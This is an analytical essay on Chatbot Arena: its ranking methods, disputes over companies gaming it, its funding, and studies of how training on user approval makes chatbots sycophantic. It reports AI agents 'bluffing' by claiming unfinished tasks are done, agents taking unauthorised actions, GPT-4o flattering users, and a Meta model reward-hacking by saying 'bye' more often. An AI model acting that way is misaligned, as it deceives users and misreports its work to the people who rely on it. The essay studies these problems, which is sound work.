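Arena-Hard is a fixed test of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers selected from users' submissions. A language model judges the answers, so a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes without waiting for voters. Singh and colleagues report that its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's ranking, and that developers widely use it to predict how a model will do there. The test's effect on any one chatbot is mostly a matter of inference.

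A correlation that high across many models doesn't guarantee that the test can distinguish two versions of the same model. The correlation may also weaken once developers use Arena-Hard results to choose versions, since the judge model doesn't rate answers exactly as voters do. AutoEvals should match voters' preferences more closely, but a reward model trained on votes will also score longer answers higher unless Arena corrects for length.

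Some automatic judges don't need votes. In November 2026, Arena described an experiment in which AI agents tried out applications that a model had built, and the results served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Arena still reported the improvement as a gain of 50 points on its own scale.

### Ranks at launch

The large companies also quote their Arena ranks when they launch models. They have an obvious incentive to adjust their models to get a better rank, but in most cases the claim that they do so is an inference.

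Arena's rules allow a model to appear in the ranking before its general release. The company must announce the early access publicly, for example in a blog post, make the model available to everyone within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena promised clearer rules in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

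### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in April 2025. Most of its lead authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and others came from universities and research institutes, including Princeton and Stanford. The Cohere researchers had noticed that one of their open models appeared in few battles. When they asked Arena why in November 2024, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. The paper acknowledges that Cohere had an interest in the outcome.

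The researchers combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the hidden models, they collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the image ranking, and no academic laboratory had any hidden models. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin. Meta's total was probably unusually high because it was about to launch Llama 4.

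Google took first place in the ranking on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with another version. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to regain the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once.

#### Who gets the prompts

Proprietary models, whose weights the developers keep private, received 61.4 percent of the data by the paper's estimate. OpenAI received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. Models with downloadable weights received 29.7 percent, and fully open-source models 8.9 percent.

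These shares add up to 100 percent, so they seem to count the places that models fill in battles. Each battle has two places, and both models receive the prompt. A company that filled 20.4 percent of the places at random would receive the prompts from about 37 percent of battles (1 − 0.796²). The large companies may therefore have seen a considerably larger share of Arena's prompts than the shares given in the paper.

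Singh and colleagues give four reasons for the inequality:

- A company with more versions on the site collects more prompts. Cohere's own share rose from 5.9 percent with one version to 19.4 percent with three.
- Arena shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 percent of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent.
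- Models that stay on the site longer collect more data. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. This had happened to 80 percent of the proprietary models, 87.8 percent of those with downloadable weights and 89 percent of the open-source ones.
- A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. A developer whose model runs on another firm's computers had to ask Arena for the data and could get at most 20 percent.

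Retirement contributes less to the inequality than the paper's tone implies, since most models in all three groups had effectively left. It could still distort the scores. If a model that is good at code retires before coding questions become common, its score will reflect the old mix of questions. The researchers simulated four models as the questions gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it is on Arena.

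Repeated questions make the data more valuable. In about 197,000 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company with a large sample from one month therefore already has a small share of the next month's test questions.

#### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a company tests N versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Each score is partly luck, because a version may happen to meet generous voters. The expected value of the highest score is therefore higher than that of any single version, even if all N versions are identical:

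E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

In the paper's simulation, a family of versions has an average score of 1200, and the best of 20 versions scores about 50 points higher. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points for the best of 10, which seems to be left over from an earlier simulation. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 27 points in the first case and about 65 in the second, so the gain depends heavily on how much the versions differ.

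The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the first gap could easily be luck. The second gap is more suggestive, but the two versions' ranges also overlap.

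Arena responded to the simulation in detail. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation's original version drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and did not use the Bradley-Terry method. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

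That estimate is reasonable for identical versions. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical versions should then score about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. But companies have little reason to test identical versions. When the versions differ, part of the winner's lead comes from voters actually preferring it, and new votes won't remove that part.

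LMArena considers this a benefit because a good test should help a company find its best model. I think that is fair if "best" means the version Arena's voters like most. Luck distorts the ranking temporarily, but real differences between versions affect everyone who uses the released model.

#### Training on Arena data

To find out how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples came from a private Cohere collection covering instructions, code, mathematics and several languages. The researchers compared the three models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

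| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112 percent. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that rise corresponds to about 200 points. Almost three-quarters of the improvement came with the first 30 percent of Arena data, so even a company with a modest supply might benefit considerably.

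LMArena replied that the experiment provides no evidence about Arena itself, because no person judged the answers. This is a serious limit, as the automated judge may favor answers that voters wouldn't. The cause of the gain is also unclear. The models learned by imitating examples, so they may have improved because the Arena examples contained better answers, not because the prompts were familiar.

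Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests knowledge, which a short round of training on chat examples would hardly increase. Open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would have been a better test. The researchers used little data and did not try to find the best mixture, so they expect that large companies could achieve larger gains.

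### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena denied having an unstated policy, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Yet in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants. The tests were not secret, but a small developer could have read the existing rules without realising that it could enter ten versions of a model.

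Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many models as Arena had room for, and that large companies had more of them. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the claim that Arena turned smaller companies away, but it doesn't address the complaint that some of them found out late about this testing.

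LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. This dispute was mostly about definitions, since the paper's current figures for models with downloadable weights and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent. LMArena explained the unequal number of battles by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users want to try them.

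Arena's first response disappointed the software developer Simon Willison. It stressed that Arena publishes a score only for the model a company releases. He thought it skipped the most interesting point, that a company can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer.

The paper ended with five recommendations. Arena's rules of April 2026 meet some of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
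|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Scores stay private unless the company releases the model |
| Limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, but more battles for new and leading models |
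| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary if some of its votes date from before release. In 2025 it planned to do this only when a company tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every model tested under a codename, but requires only "enough" new votes to remove the label. If Arena pooled old and new votes, an 11-point gain from luck in 3,000 pre-release votes would still add almost 7 points after 2,000 new ones, which could change the order of models with similar scores.

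Arena's rules on sharing data have become vaguer. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let the company share at most 20 percent of the votes after a private test. The 2026 rules say that Arena shares conversations with the AI companies, but give no percentage.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes that Arena release all its data, which would give small developers the same material as Google and OpenAI. This would make the competition fairer, but it would also let every developer tune its models to Arena's voters, which would probably increase the voters' influence on chatbots. Dominguez-Olmedo suggests that the release would also make people ask whether they really care who is at the top.

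### Who pays Arena

When LMArena became a company in the spring of 2025, it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it knew that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". Selling these became its business. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 paid evaluations were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate of the previous December. The company's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and, unlike subscription income, is not recurring.

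Reuters reported that the company raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It raised another $200 million that October, according to the data firm Preqin. The investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round.

Arena thus earns its money from some of the companies it ranks. TechCrunch described this conflict in the title *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. To address this conflict, Arena published commitments with the paid service to evaluate all models by the same method "with no preferential treatment", rank public models regardless of any commercial interest, keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open models.

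Arena has a strong commercial reason to keep these promises. Companies pay for its evaluations partly because the public trusts the ranking, and proof that Arena had sold places would destroy that trust. The code that calculates the scores is public, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the method. The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion* dates from before the paid service, so it can't show that payment affects scores.

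But a company can gain an advantage without any change to the formula. Arena decides how many versions developers can test, how often each model appears and how much data developers receive. Customers who use more battles pay more, so Arena also has a reason to welcome more tests. A strict limit on versions would make the public ranking fairer but could reduce Arena's revenue.

Outsiders can only partly check Arena's neutrality. Arena says that anyone can audit the ranking with its public data, but that data is a fraction of the total, and Singh and colleagues found that it left out the private tests. In 2026 Arena began offering outside researchers up to $50,000 per project and possible access to data. This helps, though Arena chooses the projects and sets the conditions. An auditor could check far more with access to all tests, including those of model versions that were never released.

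Sacra contrasts Arena's unpaid voters with the doctors and lawyers whom the firm Mercor hires out to AI companies at $60 to $200 an hour. The volunteers' much lower cost helps explain why a company might rely on their votes even if experts would be better judges of some answers.

### From votes to agent sessions

Side-by-side voting suits short answers but is less practical when a model spends an hour building a website, because few people would inspect two websites and all the steps taken to build them. Arena therefore uses a different method to rank agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

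In Agent Mode, a visitor works with a single model, which Arena picks at random and doesn't name even afterwards. The visitor might ask for a website, correct a mistake and download the result. When Arena launched the ranking, it reported that users had set 160,480 such tasks in one week. About 17.5 percent involved writing code and 8.9 percent involved fixing it.

The score originally combined five signals. In November 2026, Arena reduced them to four, which count equally:

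| Signal | What counts in a model's favour | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user confirms that the task is done | The user's clicks |
| Praise vs complaint | The user praises the work more than they complain | The user's messages |
| Steerability | After a correction, the next attempt satisfies the user | The user's reaction |
| Bash reliability | The model makes few errors with typed computer commands | The computer |

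Arena calls its method causal tracing. It assigns models to users at random, so the models should receive similar users and tasks on average. If users confirm success in 66 percent of one model's tasks and 60 percent of the average model's, the difference of 6 percentage points is an estimate of the model's own contribution. Arena calculates this difference for each signal and averages the results. However, the system may switch to another model when a response is about to fail, which could hide some failures.

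Users no longer vote on pairs of answers, but three of the four signals still depend on whether they are satisfied. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair for the people who visit Arena, but it can't correct for who chooses to visit. Self-selection is therefore as much of a problem as before, because those visitors may not be representative of anyone else.

These judgments are also absolute. Chen and colleagues found that voters became harder to please over time, while their choices between two models stayed about the same. Users of Agent Mode may also demand more each month. Arena limits this effect by comparing each model with the average model and giving recent sessions more weight.

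A user may also click the button for success without realizing that the agent left part of the task undone. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present such work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and the click gives them credit for it.

The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, measures this kind of failure. At launch, it covered 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. Its three measures are unauthorised actions, which go beyond what the user asked for or allowed; false attributions, which ascribe to the user something that the evidence contradicts; and deceptive completions, which are claims that a task is finished when it isn't.

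None of these definitions depends on the user's approval. An agent that deletes a folder without permission has failed, even if the user is glad to be rid of it. But the index is separate from the main agent ranking, so an agent can do well on the ranking and badly on the index.

Arena has made a similar change to its ranking of written answers. One version combines votes with labels for factual accuracy, weighted by default at 75 percent for votes and 25 percent for labels. Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles for this purpose. In all these rankings, the volunteers choose the questions and tasks.

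## What happens to models tuned to please voters

The two best-known cases of models tuned for users' approval date from April 2025. Meta released one version of a model but entered a chattier one on Arena, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people. Neither was a controlled experiment, but researchers have since run some that measure similar effects.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In its launch text for Llama 4, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model that scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was different. Arena added it to the ranking, and by 12 April it stood 32nd, according to the technology site The Decoder (2025).

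Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, while the released version wrote shorter, plainer ones.

Arena's description of the experimental version makes the high score sound like its purpose, rather than a by-product as Meta's wording suggests. Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev. In the statement that Willison reprinted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

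The fall from second to 32nd place strongly suggests that a company can win many votes by changing how a model answers. The size of the fall is a poor measure of how many votes such changes win, because Meta did not explain how it had customised the model, and some of the changes may have been real improvements. The Decoder also warned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, and noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

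People who downloaded Maverick never got the version that voters had liked. In this case the votes shaped Meta's advertising more than its product.

### Grok and the web-development ranking

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors were working to move xAI's Grok model up Arena's web-development ranking. According to a second-hand account from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that mirrored the ranking's tasks. Critics called this "hillclimbing", which means raising a test score step by step. LMArena's chief executive reportedly replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model.

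If the account is right, paid workers produced the data, but the goal was to do well in the volunteers' ranking. That goal was narrower than "web development" suggests. The site shows visitors two working web pages built from the same request. When Willison tried it in December 2024, he asked for a tool that did not use React, a popular programming library. Both models used React anyway, because the site's hidden instructions told them to. A model tuned for this ranking would get better at building React pages, which would mainly help people who want to use React.

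There seems to be no public comparison of Grok before and after this work, so the reports are evidence that xAI cared about its rank, but provide little evidence of how the work affected the model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, which separately score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

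OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that a user describes a reckless business plan. A candid answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering one scores 1 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and the thumbs signal for 20 percent, the candid answer leads by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and training makes flattery more likely.

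The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested it in several ways before release.

| Check before release | What it showed | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
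| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | It relied on approval and usage, such as thumbs and side-by-side preferences |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and launched the model. The update reached all users by Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

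The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

People who click these buttons are also self-selected, but unlike Arena's voters, they know which product they are using and rate a single answer. The case is therefore evidence about volunteers' approval in general rather than Arena's votes in particular. It also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the thumb ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

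OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned an early test phase that users could choose to join, which would add another group of volunteers.

### Training on hearts

Meta ran a cleaner test of how users' approval changes a chatbot. Users of its Meta AI assistant can mark an answer with a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the following weeks.

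They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
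| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a rise of 28 percent means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Yet the training made the model's answers more cheerful for everyone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave the most hearts.

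The helpfulness score came from another reward model, which Meta had trained on comparisons by expert annotators. The 16 percent drop therefore means the annotators would probably have liked the new answers less. The study did not measure whether the answers were less accurate. The safety score also fell. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the model is right to refuse.

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

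Answer length hardly changed, although *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier findings that direct preference optimization can make answers longer. Han and colleagues had expected this side effect and made sure their reward model's scores depended little on length. Developers can prevent a side effect they know to look for, but OpenAI did not check for sycophancy in its launch tests.

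Competition for approval may also make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated audiences. In a simulated election, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The models had been instructed to stay truthful in both cases. These figures can't be carried over to people who vote on answers to their own questions, because the audiences were simulated and the tasks were advertising, campaigning and posting, where the goal is to persuade.

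### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how hard the developer optimizes. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") because the new probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1.

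Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20 percent of the time before this training. If raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 60 times in 100, the reward model scores the endorsement ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher. With β = 1, the odds of an endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.375, so the model endorses the belief 27 percent of the time. With β = 5, it does so 65 percent of the time. If raters instead preferred the correction 60 times in 100, training with β = 5 would cut endorsements to about 3 percent.

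The size of the effect also depends on how often the model endorses the belief before training. If it never does, training has no such answers to favour.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers got a higher average reward. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept only the one with the highest reward, the chatbot became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

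The paper also conjectures that raters are most biased when they judge answers to their own questions, as Arena's voters do, because they may believe the mistake in the question. The study did not test this.

### Do Arena's votes favour agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much three sets of human preferences favor answers that agree with the user. The sets were Arena's votes; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, rated by paid crowdworkers; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators recruited in five countries. The researchers, most of them at Meta, stress that agreement is fine when the user is right, so they had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it.

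The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more supportive one, minus how often it was the less supportive one, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
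| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak. In about half of the Arena comparisons, both answers were equally supportive. In the rest, voters chose the more supportive answer 59 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that hard optimization can turn even a preference this weak into a large change in behaviour. Supportive answers may also have been better in other ways, so the 59 percent may not reflect only a taste for agreement.

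The last row, on invalid moral claims, is the most worrying for Arena. One such claim might be a user's insistence on a right to read a partner's private messages. Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that took the user's side in such cases, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. Arena voters' preference for support was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). In HH-RLHF, the preference for support was weaker at high stakes.

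The 23.4 figure is uncertain. The paper reports categories with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one had only slightly more, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. The figure also depends on a language model's judgments about which moral claims were invalid, although the full grading procedure matched people's verdicts in about 92 percent of test cases.

These results are only partial evidence for the conjecture about raters who judge their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were told to choose as if they had written the requests, showed the largest overall preference for support. However, only Arena's voters showed a strong preference for support on invalid moral claims. The three groups also saw different questions and answers, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone.

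### Evidence that preferences are not the main cause

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become much more sycophantic when trained on preferences, as they should if that training were the main source of sycophancy. The researchers used three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests, in which a user challenges a correct answer, states a political or philosophical opinion and asks for the model's view, or asks for personal advice.

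The models were already sycophantic before preference training. After the previous stage, in which a model imitates example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another four. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

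Tülu 3's tendency to echo users' opinions increased the most, from 84.8 to 92 percent. But the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 50.9 to 45.1 percent. The same training can strengthen one sycophantic habit while weakening another.

These findings are a good reason not to blame preference training for everything, but they don't show that training on volunteers' votes is harmless. The preference data for these models came largely from other language models' ratings, so the study hardly tests the effect of human votes. The example answers used in the earlier training stage also often come from existing chatbots. If those chatbots had learned to please people, the new models could have picked up the habit by imitating them.

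The study also fits Shapira and colleagues' formula better than its title suggests. On the personal advice test, the models scored between 74 and 84 percent before preference training, which left limited room for an increase. The effect could be larger on a model that doesn't already flatter people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other causes of sycophancy that don't involve voters. When they trained a small model with an automatic judge, instructions that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

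There is less evidence on accuracy. Exam scores stayed about the same in Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data, but that exam was a poor test of honesty in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to sound warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. That finding is relevant to the cheerful tone that Meta's hearts produced, though Ibrahim and colleagues did not train models on volunteers' votes.

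### Arena ranks and capability tests

In November 2026, the most capable model did not do best with Arena's voters, as it usually should if companies tuned their best models mainly for Arena. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points on this index, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Less than a week later, Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. On Arena's text ranking for 16 to 22 November, Fable 5.2 was seventh, Gemini 4 Carbon was first, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

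Chance doesn't explain Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2. The margins of error in IT之家's column are 10 points for Carbon and 9 for Fable 5.2, so their ranges don't overlap. But only Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had ranges wholly above Fable 5.2's, so Fable 5.2 might really have been third.

Arena's visitors preferred Carbon for written answers but Fable 5.2 for working websites and long tasks, so the conflict is not simply between voters and tests. In the same week, voters ranked Fable 5.2 first for web development, with 1824 points to Carbon's 1769, a gap that corresponds to winning 58 percent of battles between the two. On the agent ranking a week earlier, IT之家 reported a net improvement of 30.5 percent for Fable 5.2 and 16.9 percent for Carbon.

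Rankings also differ between capability tests. Carbon took first place on another index of benchmarks in late October, before Fable 5.2 came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led in four of the index's nine tests, including tests of science and knowledge, but not in coding or office work. Its first place on Arena therefore can't be dismissed as the result of a pleasing style.

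The text ranking may also fail to separate strong models. In November, only five points separated the six Claude models in places five to ten, which included both the new Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, a model that had been near the top since at least September. For web development, by contrast, Fable 5.2 was 96 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in the week of 9 to 15 November. Either the newer models write no better answers to ordinary questions, or most voters can't see the difference. Voters do notice some changes, though, since Opus 4.8 scored 1482, about 20 points below the older Opus 4.6.

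The rankings can't show whether Google tunes its models for voters and Anthropic doesn't. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's models held the top two places on the text ranking in early September. 杨 (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September and that Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later. A company's priorities are unlikely to have changed in four days. Google may have aimed for votes, or it may have built a model that explains things well and won votes as a result.

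The November results are better evidence against the strong claim that every leading company must put Arena's voters first. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 even though it scored no higher with those voters than Opus 4.6 did. The company may have tried to win text votes without making visible progress, but it probably cared more about coding and long tasks, where the gains were large.

The gap between the rankings doesn't measure sycophancy. A model can top a capability index and still flatter its users, or lead Arena because its answers are clear and correct. Measuring the effect of training on votes would require testing the same models for sycophancy and accuracy before and after that training. Companies could do this with their own models, but outsiders rarely have access to the intermediate versions.

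## Paid annotators: a chosen but equally narrow group

Instead of relying on volunteers, AI companies can hire annotators, test them and tell them what a good answer looks like. But they usually hire for skill and agreement with their own judgments, not to match a population, as researchers do when they pay a representative sample.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

The most detailed public account of such a group concerns InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test with four parts:

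- They flagged sensitive passages, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again checked how often they agreed with the researchers.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

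OpenAI looked for about 75 percent agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by judgment. The ranking test favoured people who already shared the researchers' taste, so OpenAI had selected people by its own standard before anyone rated an answer for training.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

| Question | Answers |
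|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities 5% each |
| Age | 18 to 24: 26%; 25 to 34: 47%; 35 to 64: 26%; 65 or over: none |
| Highest education | Master's degree 37%, undergraduate degree 53%, high school 11% |

In a group this small, 22 percent is four people, and the contractors who skipped the survey may have differed from those who answered. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what AI companies publish about this work, reports that 53 percent were based in Southeast Asia, but in the original table that figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The 21 annotators from an earlier OpenAI team who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American.

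Each contractor had far more influence than an Arena voter. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine answers to each. That is about 830 rankings per contractor, while the average voter identifier in Arena's public log has fewer than four votes.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly increase agreement, though the two groups may not have judged equally difficult answers. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor rate most comparisons, so it is seldom possible to tell from the data, as with Arena's votes, where a second rater would have disagreed.

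### How the company's standard passes through the rater

For the final evaluation of the models, OpenAI told the contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer used clear language, addressed the question the user meant to ask and was not "overly long or rambling". A truthful answer corrected any false assumption in the question. Truth and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, so the contractors were to prefer a less truthful or more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, the difference in truth or harm was slight, and little was at stake.

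When the contractors rated the training data, however, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. They could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

InstructGPT sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. On Arena, by contrast, Caoui found that tentative wording loses an answer votes. A developer could therefore end up with a model that hedges too much if it trains on the contractors' judgments, or too little if it trains on Arena votes.

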